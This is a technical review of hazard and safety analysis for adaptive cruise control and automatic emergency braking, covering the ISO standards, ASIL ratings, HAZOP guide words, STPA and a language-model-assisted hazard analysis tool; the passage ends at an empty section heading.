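# Safety analysis of automated speed control and automatic emergency braking

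## What speed control and automatic braking do, and what a safety analysis asks

Automated speed control accelerates and brakes a car to hold a set speed and a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control is a common form. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate feature that detects when a collision appears imminent and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force to the driver's own braking. This definition follows *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposal to make AEB compulsory.

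Both features depend on an estimate of what lies ahead of the car, which often comes from a neural network, a program that learns from training examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Engineers analysing the safety of such a feature ask how the whole car could behave dangerously, what inside the car or on the road would cause this, and how much harm would follow. They then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to put the car on the road.

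### From the sensor to the brakes

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards another car that has stopped in its lane. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) models this situation as a chain of components, each processing the output of the one before.

A sensor, such as a camera or a lidar (a device that measures distance with laser light), first turns the scene into a stream of frames. An object detector then estimates the distance to the stopped car from each frame. If it finds nothing within its maximum range, it outputs that range, which the rest of the system treats as an empty road. A tracker combines the latest estimates into one running estimate. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model, the tracker drops an object only after a fixed number of consecutive frames without a detection, so a single missed detection in the middle of an approach doesn't affect the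 rest of the system. A separate odometry component measures the car's own speed, for example from the rotation of the wheels.

Distance and speed then go to the driving policy, the rules for how the car should act. The policy computes the braking needed to stop at a chosen gap behind the stopped car. While that figure is below a comfortable minimum, the car continues at its set speed. Once the figure reaches the minimum, the policy requests exactly that much braking, up to the car's maximum, and the brakes apply it.

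In this model, only the detector uses machine learning. The tracker and the policy are conventional software, so engineers can specify precisely what each should do and check the code against that specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider such a specification typically infeasible for a detector that uses deep neural networks, because the network computes a very complex function of many pixels. They therefore treat the sensor and detector together as a source of random error and estimate the error rates by testing. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, note that some vehicles also use machine learning for mapping and decision-making.

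The detector's position near the start of the chain matters because the components that choose the car's actions cannot check the picture of the world they receive against a second source, as Molloy and McDermid point out. Even an error-free policy can therefore drive the car into an obstacle. Manufacturers usually combine cameras with radar or lidar to offset the weaknesses of each sensor. Cameras, for instance, perform poorly in low light and in scenes that mix very bright and very dark areas. Even with this improvement, the policy still depends on the combined result being correct.

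### Two braking formulas

Later calculations rest on two formulas from school mechanics. A car that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a time of *v*/*a* to stop, and its average speed over that time is *v*/2. Multiplying the two gives the stopping distance:

stopping distance = *v*² / (2*a*)

Turning the formula round gives the deceleration a car needs in order to stop within the distance it has left:

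required deceleration = *v*² / (2 × distance left)

A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking gently at 1 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225/2, or 112.5, metres to stop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add a gap of 5 metres between it and the stopped car ahead, so braking has to begin when that car is 117.5 metres away.

If the car brakes at exactly the required level, that level stays at 1 m/s² until the car stops, because the square of its speed shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. Any time spent not braking raises the required level. If the car holds 15 m/s for the first 3.75 seconds, it uses half of its 112.5 metres and needs 2 m/s² over the other half. If it is still travelling at 15 m/s with 28 metres left, it needs 4 m/s², and with 14 metres left it needs 8 m/s², the maximum braking in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example. If it starts braking any later, it will overrun its stopping point,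 with only the 5-metre gap to spare.

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the same gentle stop from 30 m/s takes 450 metres, four times the distance from 15 m/s. A designer must therefore use a detector with a very long range or accept harder braking at high speed. Stopping distance also depends on grip. On a road so slippery that the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it must start braking from 15 m/s at least 28 metres before the obstacle, instead of 14. These figures leave out the time needed to detect the obstacle and for the brakes to act, so a real car has somewhat less room.

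### Continuous control, last-moment control and the driver

Speed control acts throughout a journey. It normally starts to slow the car far in advance and brakes gently, so an error that lasts a few frames leaves time to recover. AEB is inactive during almost all driving and acts only when little time remains. In the example, a system that waited until it needed full braking would start 14 metres from its stopping point, which is less than a second away at 15 m/s. A few missed frames that adaptive cruise control could recover from may use up most of that time.

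The two features also differ in what has to go wrong before an error does harm. If AEB fails to brake, a crash follows only if the driver or the speed control has already failed to slow the car. Braking for nothing can do harm without any earlier failure, and the driver has no reason to expect it. An analyst therefore cannot apply one feature's tolerable error rate to the other, even where both use the same camera and detector.

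It also matters who is watching the road. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the International Organization for Standardization uses the same scale in its standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). Up to Level 2, the driver monitors the road and takes over when something goes wrong, even if the system handles both steering and speed. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but a user must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system provides its own fallback. Levels 1 to 4 have a limited operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers designed the feature for. Molloy and McDermid place AEB at Level 0, because it helps only momentarily, and adaptive cruise control at Level 1.

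A driver-assistance feature and a driverless car could use much the same software to hold speed and distance, but their safety analyses would have to differ substantially. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that an assistance system relies on the driver to intervene, while a driverless vehicle may have nobody on board who can, and other road users often have little power to prevent a crash.

### Missed and false detections

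A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when the perception system fails to report an object that is there. A false detection, or false positive, occurs when it reports an object or a threat that is not there. Czarnecki and Kuwajima express both in terms of the detector's maximum range. If an object is closer than that range and the detector outputs the maximum, it has missed the object. If no object is within range and the detector outputs a shorter distance, the detection is false. If the detector finds a real object but places it too near or too far away, it has made a distance error.

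Missed and false detections cause different crashes and endanger different people. After a missed detection, the car may not brake and may hit whatever is in front. Molloy and McDermid describe how the system then classifies an area containing an obstacle, perhaps a person, as drivable road. After a false detection, the car may brake on an empty road, and a vehicle behind may run into it. This endangers the occupants of the following vehicle, whose driver cannot know what the detector reported.

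A detector usually gives each object a confidence score, and the designer chooses how high the score must be before the car acts on it. Lowering this threshold makes the car respond to more real obstacles but also to more false ones, which reduces rear-end crashes into the vehicle ahead but increases rear-end crashes from behind. Better sensors and better training can reduce both error rates, which adjusting the threshold alone cannot do.

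Not every detection error is dangerous. A miss in a single frame may briefly interrupt braking, and the car can compensate by braking slightly harder afterwards. If the same error persists over many frames during one approach, the car can end up too close to stop in time. An analyst therefore needs to know whether errors are scattered or clustered, which a detector's average error rate over a large set of images does not show.

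### How three standards divide the work

If the car in the example does not brake because a chip in the brake controller failed or a programming error corrupted the speed measurement, the case belongs to functional safety. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and the ISO 26262 series covers it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets requirements for the early hazard analysis and risk assessment. It explicitly excludes the systems' nominal performance, meaning how well they work when nothing has broken.

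The car may also fail to brake when every component works as built. The detector may be unable to recognise a car in fog, or the engineers may have specified too short a following distance. ISO 21448 covers these cases under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO calls the underlying weaknesses "functional insufficiencies" and divides them into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. Its example of an insufficiency of specification is an incomplete specification of the distance that adaptive cruise control should keep. A sensor's limited range is a performance insufficiency.

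ISO addresses such weaknesses in ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, though it acknowledges that they could be considered design faults and handled under the latter. It separates the two because ISO 26262 deals with departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. A detector that misses a vehicle in fog while performing exactly as its developers expected has not departed from its intended function. ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention systems and to automation from Level 1 to Level 5, which includes both features discussed here. It excludes cyberattacks, which have their own standard, and is not intended for established functions such as airbags.

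ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals with the learned component itself. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also adds guidance on topics that neither standard treats in depth, such as managing training data and deriving safety requirements for a trained model. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the other two standards because that analysis concerns the whole vehicle. A manufacturer must still use those standards to work out how dangerous a missed detection would be before using ISO/PAS 8800 to set requirements for the detector.

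ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project, which is a structured case, with evidence, that the AI components are safe enough. It sets no general pass mark for a neural network, because ISO judged that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to secure an acceptably low risk in every case. What each document covers may change, since ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision and gave ISO 21448 the same status in October 2025.

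### Severity, exposure and controllability

Analysts working under ISO 26262 rank hazards by rating each one on three scales. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) give the definitions in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, a study for the US Federal Transit Administration. Severity is the extent of harm to people. Exposure is the likelihood of being in a situation where the hazardous behaviour would matter, such as approaching stopped traffic; it does not measure how often the system fails. Controllability is the ability of the driver or other people to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

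| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
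| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The controllability classes are loosely worded, but Becker and colleagues explain them with numbers. They describe C2 as a hazard that 90 to 99 per cent of drivers can avert, and C3 as one that fewer than 90 per cent can.

The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The level determines how rigorously engineers must design and check whatever is meant to prevent the hazard. Combinations below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and need no special measures under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table of combinations. When all three classes are 1 or higher, their sum determines every entry: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything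 lower gives QM.

For the stopped car, the ASIL given by the sum depends on how easily a driver can step in. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's cautious estimate puts an impact at the full 15 m/s in S3, and drivers meet stationary traffic often enough to suggest E4. If an attentive driver could easily brake in time (C1), a malfunction that stops the speed control from braking rates ASIL B. The same malfunction rates ASIL C if controllability is C2, and ASIL D if there is no driver to step in (C3).

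Becker and colleagues reached comparable results for a 12-metre city bus. They rated the hazards of adaptive cruise control and AEB between A and C. Across all the systems they studied, excessive braking reached C but insufficient braking reached only B, largely because they assumed that a trained bus driver could still stop the bus with the brake pedal. In SAE's guidance for cars, ratings for insufficient braking go up to D because the guidance also covers faults in the basic brakes that leave the pedal without effect. The bus ratings are expert judgements about a generic bus, and Becker and colleagues expect that a manufacturer analysing its own design might reach different ones.

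An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is poorly suited to a detector's weaknesses. Strict coding and redundant chips reduce malfunctions, but they do not help a correctly functioning network recognise a car in fog. ISO 21448 therefore uses the severity and controllability classes but does not use an ASIL to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If a hazard is above class 0 for both, analysts must investigate its causes and compare the risk with an acceptance criterion. This criterion, often a maximum crash rate, is the level of risk below which they judge the feature safe enough.

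The two routes can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They considered the case where perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable. The hazard was rated QM under ISO 26262, but its S2 and C2 ratings were high enough to require further risk assessment under ISO 21448. They conclude that developers should not exempt QM-rated AI components from analysis. Their reasoning is sound, but the example gives little indication of how large the problem is, because they assumed that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptance criterion.

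### The chain from weakness to harm

ISO 21448 describes how a weakness in the system can lead to an injury. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition, such as fog or an unusual vehicle, activates it. A component then produces a wrong output, which can lead to hazardous behaviour. This is an action of the whole car that can cause harm in some situations. Harm occurs only if the surroundings make the behaviour dangerous and the people involved fail to prevent the harm.

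The table traces a missed detection and a false detection through these steps. The false detection builds on an ISO example in which an AEB system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

| Step | Missed detection | False detection | Clause of ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Detector performs poorly in low contrast | Detector confuses some signs with vehicles | 7 |
| Triggering condition | Fog around a stopped car | A sign that looks like a vehicle from the approaching car | 7 |
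| Wrong output | No object over many frames | A vehicle ahead that does not exist | 7 |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car does not brake | Car brakes hard | 6 |
| Dangerous situation | Stopped car in the lane | Another vehicle following closely | 6 |
| Failure to avert harm | Driver does not brake in time | Following driver cannot stop | 6 |
| Harm | Injuries in a crash with the car ahead | Injuries in a crash from behind | 6 |

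Analysts can begin the Clause 6 work before anyone has chosen a detector, because it examines what a hazardous behaviour would do, whatever its cause. They need the design for Clause 7, where they look for the weaknesses and triggering conditions that could produce the behaviour.

Some road conditions can matter to only one half of the chain. In an example from Czarnecki and Kuwajima, an obstacle's colour may affect whether a camera-based detector finds it, but not what happens if the car fails to brake. Road friction strongly affects whether the car can stop but, in their example, doesn't change the camera image. The presence of the obstacle matters to both halves. Sorting conditions this way lets an analyst leave colour out of a braking calculation and friction out of an image test.

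ISO 21448 covers two kinds of driver misuse when a manufacturer could reasonably foresee them. Direct misuse may create the triggering condition. For example, a driver can switch on a motorway feature in a city, where the car fails to respond to a stop sign. In indirect misuse, the driver does not cause the system's error but is unable to correct it, for example after falling asleep while a Level 2 system steers.

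The remaining clauses turn this chain into a development process. Clause 5 covers the specification and design from which the analysis starts. If the estimated risk is too high, engineers change the system under Clause 8, perhaps with a better sensor or a lower maximum speed, and repeat the analysis. Clause 9 covers the strategy for verification and validation. Engineers then test known dangerous scenarios (Clause 10) and search for unknown ones (Clause 11) before evaluating the remaining risk and deciding whether to release the system (Clause 12). Under Clause 13, which ISO added when it turned an earlier specification into the 2022 standard, manufacturers monitor cars already on the road for new problems and feed these back into the analysis.

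## Finding hazardous behaviours on paper

An analyst can start listing hazardous behaviours as soon as someone has written down what the feature should do. One way is to take each function in turn and use a fixed set of words to ask how it could go wrong. Another is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst draws the feature as a loop of commands and feedback and looks for circumstances that would make a command unsafe.

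### Guide words applied to two functions

Guide-word analysis comes from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), a technique for examining industrial processes. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) applies it to AEB with words such as "no", "unintended", "late", "more", "less", "inverted" and "intermittent". The analyst pairs each word with each function and writes down what the whole car would then do. Some pairs make no sense, such as "more" with a warning light that is either on or off.

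For the function "brake for a stopped vehicle", "no" means the car does not brake, "late" means it starts braking too late, and "intermittent" means it stops braking for a while. All three are braking interruptions. "Less" means insufficient braking, and "more" means hard braking. "Unintended" means the car brakes for a vehicle that isn't there.

The function "keep a safe distance" also involves the accelerator. "No" again gives a braking interruption, this time because the car fails to slow down when the vehicle ahead does. "Less" leaves too short a gap, so any later braking has to be harder. "More" leaves an unnecessarily long gap, which is mostly a nuisance unless the car brakes sharply to open it. "Inverted" is the most dangerous, because the car accelerates when it should slow down.

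| Hazardous behaviour | Guide words that lead to it | Likely collision |
|---|---|---|
| Braking interruption | No, late, intermittent | Car hits the vehicle ahead |
| Insufficient braking | Less | Car hits the vehicle ahead, usually at lower speed |
| Hard braking | More | Following vehicle hits the car, or the car skids into a vehicle alongside |
| False braking | Unintended (braking) | Following vehicle hits the car |
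| Unintended acceleration | Inverted, unintended (acceleration) | Car hits the vehicle ahead |

The table contains no causes, so it stays valid when engineers replace the detector.

Analysts then rate each behaviour in the situations where it could do harm. *Application of STPA methodology to an automotive system* (Abidi Nasri, 2018), a bachelor's thesis written with the carmaker Daimler, does this for a conventional cruise control. Such a system holds a set speed but does not sense the vehicle ahead. The table gives the severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) classes and the resulting automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

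| Situation | Unintended acceleration | Unintended deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | S2, E4, C3: ASIL C | S2, E4, C2: ASIL B |
| Urban traffic | S2, E4, C3: ASIL C | S2, E3, C3: ASIL B |
| Intersection | S3, E3, C3: ASIL C | S2, E3, C3: ASIL B |
| Off-road | S2, E2, C3: ASIL A | S2, E2, C3: ASIL A |
| Setting off | S1, E3, C3: ASIL A | S0, E3, C0: QM |
| Parking | S1, E4, C3: ASIL B | – |

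A requirement that covers every situation takes the highest level in its column, so preventing unintended acceleration rates C and preventing unintended deceleration rates B. On the motorway, the two hazards differ by only one class of controllability, because Abidi Nasri judged that the people involved have more time to react to a slowing car than to an accelerating one. In urban traffic, they differ by only one class of exposure, perhaps because slowing down is dangerous only when another car is close behind. Both differences are estimates, and experiments with drivers can test the one in controllability.

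For AEB, Abbaspour and colleagues assign ASIL D to a missed obstacle at motorway speed and ASIL C to a false detection that triggers maximum braking. The ASIL D rating is hard to justify for a car with a driver, because it requires the top class on all three scales, including E4 for exposure. Motorway driving is common, but AEB matters only in the rare cases when a collision is imminent and the driver has not responded. The paper does not give the three classes behind each level, so a reader cannot tell which situation the rating refers to.

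Guide words can also miss requirements that cannot all be met, such as those in the same paper. The AEB system must detect obstacles within 150 metres, warn the driver at least two seconds before it brakes, and stop from 100 km/h within 40 metres. It must also work at up to 150 km/h and in snow. Stopping from 100 km/h in 40 metres takes a deceleration of about 9.6 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach on snow. At 150 km/h, the same deceleration needs 90 metres, and the car covers another 83 metres during the warning. The total is 173 metres, so a car that first detects a stationary obstacle at 150 metres cannot give the full warning and still stop in time.

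The analysis produced 18 hazardous scenarios, but neither problem is among them. Each guide word describes a departure from the requirements, so guide words alone don't prompt an analyst to ask whether the requirements are achievable. Under ISO 21448, both problems are insufficiencies of specification.

### Unsafe commands and their causes

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA on the premise that accidents come from inadequate control. A component failure is one way to lose control of a car, but components that all work as specified can also combine to produce a dangerous command.

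The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses under bad conditions. Next comes a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what information comes back. The analyst then examines every command for four kinds of error:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
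- It gives a command that creates a hazard.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends the command too soon or continues it for too long.

Each case that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action. For each one, the analyst works out scenarios that could cause it and writes constraints that the design must satisfy.

*Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) applies these steps to a car that has no driver to fall back on. The losses it considers are a collision with an object that can move, a collision with one that cannot, and an injury to passengers without any collision, for example through sudden braking. Counting such injuries as a loss keeps the analysis from favouring harder braking in every case of doubt.

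Their control structure is a loop. The AEB controller sends the brakes a command between 0 and 100 per cent of braking force, and the brakes slow the vehicle. Sensors observe the vehicle and its surroundings, and a state estimator turns their signals into the information the controller uses. AEB must act once the car is closer to an obstacle than the "collision imminent braking distance", a threshold that depends on speed and road conditions. The first unsafe control action on their list is giving no braking command inside that distance.

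According to Sharma and colleagues, one reason the controller might not brake is that it wrongly predicts another road user's path, placing it farther from the car than the real one. They note that poor image processing could cause this error. They also turned their constraints into technical requirements and compared these with an existing automated vehicle to find gaps in its design.

In adaptive cruise control, by contrast, the dangerous command may be one the controller should not have given. Suppose a car is following a slower vehicle, and its set speed is well above the speed of both. On a bend, the detector misses the vehicle ahead for several frames. The tracker drops it, so the driving policy receives the same reading as it would for an empty road. The policy then accelerates the car towards the set speed, as its specification requires.

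| Step | AEB (Sharma and colleagues) | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Collision with an object that can move | Collision with the vehicle ahead |
| Hazard | Car is closer to the object than the minimum safe distance | Car is too close to the vehicle ahead for its speed |
| Unsafe control action | No braking command inside the collision-imminent distance | Command to accelerate while a slower vehicle is still ahead |
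| Causal scenario | Controller uses a wrong prediction of the object's path | Tracker has discarded the vehicle after repeated misses |
| Constraint | AEB must command braking inside that distance | After losing a vehicle, the car must not accelerate until it has evidence that the lane is clear |

The same command to accelerate has other possible causes, and each requires a different constraint. If the distance reading is old, the controller needs a limit on the age of its data. If the driver pressed "resume" without remembering the stored speed, the display has to show that speed before the car acts on it. An analyst using guide words would also have found unintended acceleration, but STPA adds a procedure for finding its causes.

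The four kinds of error leave out the strength of a command, which is essential for brakes. Sharma and colleagues list too little braking force as a separate unsafe action. In *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (2026), Zhong, Fang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker BYD add two prompts, drawing on HAZOP. One covers commands that are too strong or too weak, and the other covers commands that the hardware carries out wrongly.

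### Errors that recur in the published analyses

In most of these analyses, the controller responds correctly to wrong information about the road. Sharma and colleagues tried to search for the causes systematically. They combined four parts of the loop (sensors, controller, actuator and vehicle) with four faults in the information (missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed) and four reasons (spoofing by an attacker, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure). That gives 64 combinations to check. None of the four reasons covers a detector that works as built but still fails to recognise a car. Their own example of poor image processing therefore fits the grid badly, although it is the most relevant cause for a camera with a neural network.

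Late data is another frequent cause. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) analyses a system that warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not respond. It identifies 14 commands or signals that could be inadequate and derives 22 hazards from them, 16 of them rated catastrophic. Missing and late signals were mostly rated catastrophic, while those that came too early were rated moderate or negligible. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reprints the full list of causes, in which delayed communication appears under 14 of the 22 hazards. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, a distance reading that is half a second old overstates the distance by 7.5 metres, more than half of the 14 metres the car needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

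Mode confusion arises when what the driver believes the feature is doing doesn't match the controller's mode. Abidi Nasri found 26 unsafe control actions for cruise control, 17 of them by the driver. In one scenario, the driver releases the button that lowers the set speed, but the controller stays in that mode and slows the car until a vehicle behind hits it. In another, the driver brakes but the cruise control does not switch off. The driver can also be misinformed, as in eight of the 17 driver scenarios, which are all caused by a speed display that reads too low. Abidi Nasri attributes this repetition to having simplified the system.

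Two controllers may also send conflicting commands to the same brakes. Zhong and colleagues list such conflicts among the causes and recommend analysing the drive, the brakes and AEB in one control structure, because separate analyses can miss how they interact. The collision avoidance system that Sulaman and colleagues studied contains such a conflict. Pressing the brake pedal during automatic braking can add force, but it also deactivates the system for that collision, so a driver who presses too lightly might end up with less braking than before. The STPA table rates an unsafe reset by the driver's braking as negligible, on the grounds that automatic braking will still prevent the crash. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with a design in which the driver's braking turns automatic braking off.

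Published work on adaptive cruise control gives less detail. Zhong and colleagues cite an STPA by Özçetin and colleagues that identified 33 unsafe control actions. In *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system* (2022), Xia, Xi and colleagues combined STPA with guide words, risk ratings and fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes. They conclude that STPA adds requirements about interactions between components and about human decisions, while the other methods supply the safety goals and integrity levels.

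### Comparing the methods by counting

Several groups have applied two methods to the same system to try to show that one is better. The most transparent comparison is between STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst considers how each component could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. The analyst also ranks the failures by scoring severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplying the three scores, for a maximum of 125.

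For their 2017 paper, Sulaman and colleagues reused the 22 hazards from the earlier STPA of the collision avoidance system. A co-author who had not seen those results then did an FMEA from the same system description and listed 21 failures. A wrong estimate of the collision probability and failures in switching between automatic and manual braking scored highest, at 80 points each. Both analyses took about the same time.

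Together the lists contain 30 distinct hazards, of which 11 appear on both lists, 11 only on the STPA list and 8 only on the FMEA list. The paper reports 13 in common because it counts FMEA entries, and two STPA hazards each match two of these. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods give similar results, and that STPA gives more detailed causes.

The three hazards in which a false signal makes the car brake unnecessarily appear only on the STPA list, even though the paper uses false brake activation as an example when it explains how FMEA works. Five of the failures that appear only in the FMEA have the highest severity score, including the two braking handovers and an attacker posing as a sensor. Their absence from the STPA list weakens a hypothesis from the 2014 study that STPA helps analysts with limited experience find a complete set of catastrophic hazards.

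The totals also depend on judgements about which entries match. The FMEA entry for erroneous radar and camera output and the STPA hazard of incorrect input from object detection look like the same problem, but each is counted as missing from the other method's list. The same is true of the FMEA failure in which the brake controller does not activate the brakes properly and the STPA hazard of a missing brake signal.

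Nobody has a complete list of hazards for this system, so no one can say what share either analyst found. A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake gives a rough estimate of the total. They mark one catch, release it and check what proportion of a second catch carries marks. The FMEA matched half of the 22 STPA hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, the total is about 38, which is twice the 19 distinct hazards on its list and eight more than the two lists contain together. If the two doubtful pairs count as matches, the estimate drops to 32, and the two lists contain 28.

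This calculation assumes that the analysts searched independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Both worked from the same description and probably missed some of the same hazards, which would make the true total higher. Neither list includes a hazard caused by human error, for instance, although the driver can ignore the warning or interrupt the braking. Each method also had only one analyst, so differences between the lists could come from the method or the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five years in research.

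The cruise control comparison has a different weakness. Abidi Nasri derived 18 safety constraints, compared them with 7 safety goals from an earlier Daimler hazard assessment and concluded that 11 constraints were new. That figure is 18 minus 7, but the thesis's table matches six constraints to existing goals, which leaves 12 without a counterpart. Four of those six correspond to the same two goals, both about preventing unwanted acceleration. STPA constraints are narrower than safety goals, so STPA would probably produce a longer list even if both analyses covered the same dangers. The STPA also missed one Daimler goal, that the car must not set off in the wrong direction.

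Two Daimler experts evaluated the combined method in a questionnaire. They agreed that it identifies constraints systematically, but one saw no clear balance of cost and benefit. Effort is a concern with STPA. Even for this simplified system, Abidi Nasri had to limit the number of scenarios. Sharma and colleagues dropped their more detailed scenarios after finding that the causes began to repeat. The 2014 analysis of the collision avoidance system took about one week for the unsafe commands and two for their causes, alongside other work.

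Zhong and colleagues count causal factors, not hazards, and report 67.7 per cent more with STPA than with FMEA in one case, and 42.1 per cent more than with a fault tree in another. Their worked example is steering. Their version of STPA includes prompts for cyberattacks, corrosion and magnetic interference, and an analyst who works through more prompts will write down more causes. The percentages do not show how many of the extra causes are likely, or how many would have led engineers to change the design.

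### Hazard analysis with a language model

A language model can quickly generate entries from a list of prompts. Abbaspour and colleagues built a tool in which a generative AI model extracts functions from the requirements, applies the guide words, proposes hazardous scenarios and ratings, and drafts safety goals. An engineer reviews and corrects each step. The researchers gave the same AEB task to two groups of four safety engineers, one with the tool and one without.

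The group without the tool took 100 hours to reach 80 per cent coverage, while the group with it took 20 hours to reach 100 per cent. The paper describes this as up to 80 per cent less time and 20 per cent more hazards, but if coverage means the share of hazards found, going from 80 to 100 per cent would be an increase of 25 per cent.

The time saving is plausible, since much of the work is filling in tables and keeping them consistent. The coverage figure is much less well supported. A score of 100 per cent requires a complete list to measure against, and the paper does not explain where that list came from. If the list was the assisted group's own output, that group was certain to score 100 per cent.

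The published tables give a reason for doubt. The tool derived 19 malfunctions, including "braking stopped too late", in which the car keeps braking after the danger has passed. This malfunction is missing from the 18 scenarios in the final table. A following vehicle could hit a car that behaves this way, so the analysis dropped a relevant hazard. The scenarios also leave out interactions with other features, such as a speed control that accelerates while AEB is trying to brake. Each side had only one group, so differences between the engineers could also explain part of the result. Newer models might do better, but a fair test would need a reference list that someone else drew up in advance, for example from crashes and recalls of similar systems.

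### Whether a learned component changes the analysis

Most of these methods predate neural networks in cars, and researchers disagree about how much the methods have to change. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue for a substantial extension of STPA. They surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning and found that nearly all model only the system in operation, although an operational failure may originate much earlier, in the training data or the design of the network. Their method, DeepSTPA, therefore adds control loops for each stage of development, with the developers as controllers and their design choices as commands. It also divides the network into layers and treats each layer as a part that can fail.

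DeepSTPA analyses an experimental AEB system that uses reinforcement learning to learn when to brake. The program practises in simulation and receives a score, or reward, for what happens. Its network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the system chooses the action with the highest estimate. One unsafe control action in DeepSTPA is an incomplete reward. If developers penalise crashes but not needless braking, for example, the system may learn to brake far too often. Another is an error in the network's estimates, which can make not braking look better than it is.

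The reward example shows what the extension can add, because an analyst who looked only at the finished car would see needless braking but could not trace it to the developers' mistake. The entries about layers are less convincing. One entry is that the network may examine its input in steps that are too coarse, but it includes no way to judge this without testing the network. The resulting requirements, such as more varied training data, are good practice for almost any network and set no limit on how often the car may fail to brake.

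Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an STPA of AEB that other researchers published in 2021. By their own assessment, STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA does so "comprehensively", but DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. They don't give the number of hazards each method found. DeepSTPA keeps the original control loop and adds others, so it was very unlikely to produce a shorter list of hazards.

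Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm also treat AI as a reason to change current practice. In their 2026 paper, they warn against exempting QM-rated AI components from analysis, and argue that these components need extra scrutiny because they are opaque and unpredictable. In their hands-off driving example, they trace the wrong judgement about the road to a problem in what the network had learned, so they require different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a suitable road.

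*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from TU Braunschweig and several companies, including Mercedes-Benz, argues against dividing safety problems so sharply into those with AI and those without. In the researchers' view, much of the difficulty comes from the open world. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, but they have to define safe behaviour for those situations whatever technology they use. They accept that some problems are specific to learned components: engineers cannot follow the reasoning inside the network, small changes in the input can alter the output sharply, and the safety argument depends on the quality of a dataset. They want analysts to start with the behaviour of the whole vehicle and treat these problems as particular sources of risk.

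The Qualcomm example supports this view better than it supports its own emphasis on AI. Under ISO 26262, the hazard's S2 and C2 ratings give QM only if exposure is E2 or lower, whereas ISO 21448 does not screen hazards out by exposure at this stage. A hand-written rule that misjudged the road would receive the same ratings, and the two standards would differ on it in the same way. The practical advice still holds, because a QM rating does not measure how well a component performs, and a network's weaknesses are harder to find by inspection than a rule's.

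For the stopped car, the hazardous behaviours in the first table apply equally to a radar with a fixed threshold and a camera with a neural network, but the difference between them matters when the analyst turns a hazard into a requirement. Analysts usually do this by negating the hazard. For example, the first safety goal that Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi derive for AEB is that the system "shall detect all obstacles" in the car's path. No detector finds every obstacle in every frame, so for a neural network the goal has to state how many misses the car can tolerate, and at what distance from the obstacle.

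## Calculating which detection errors lead to a crash

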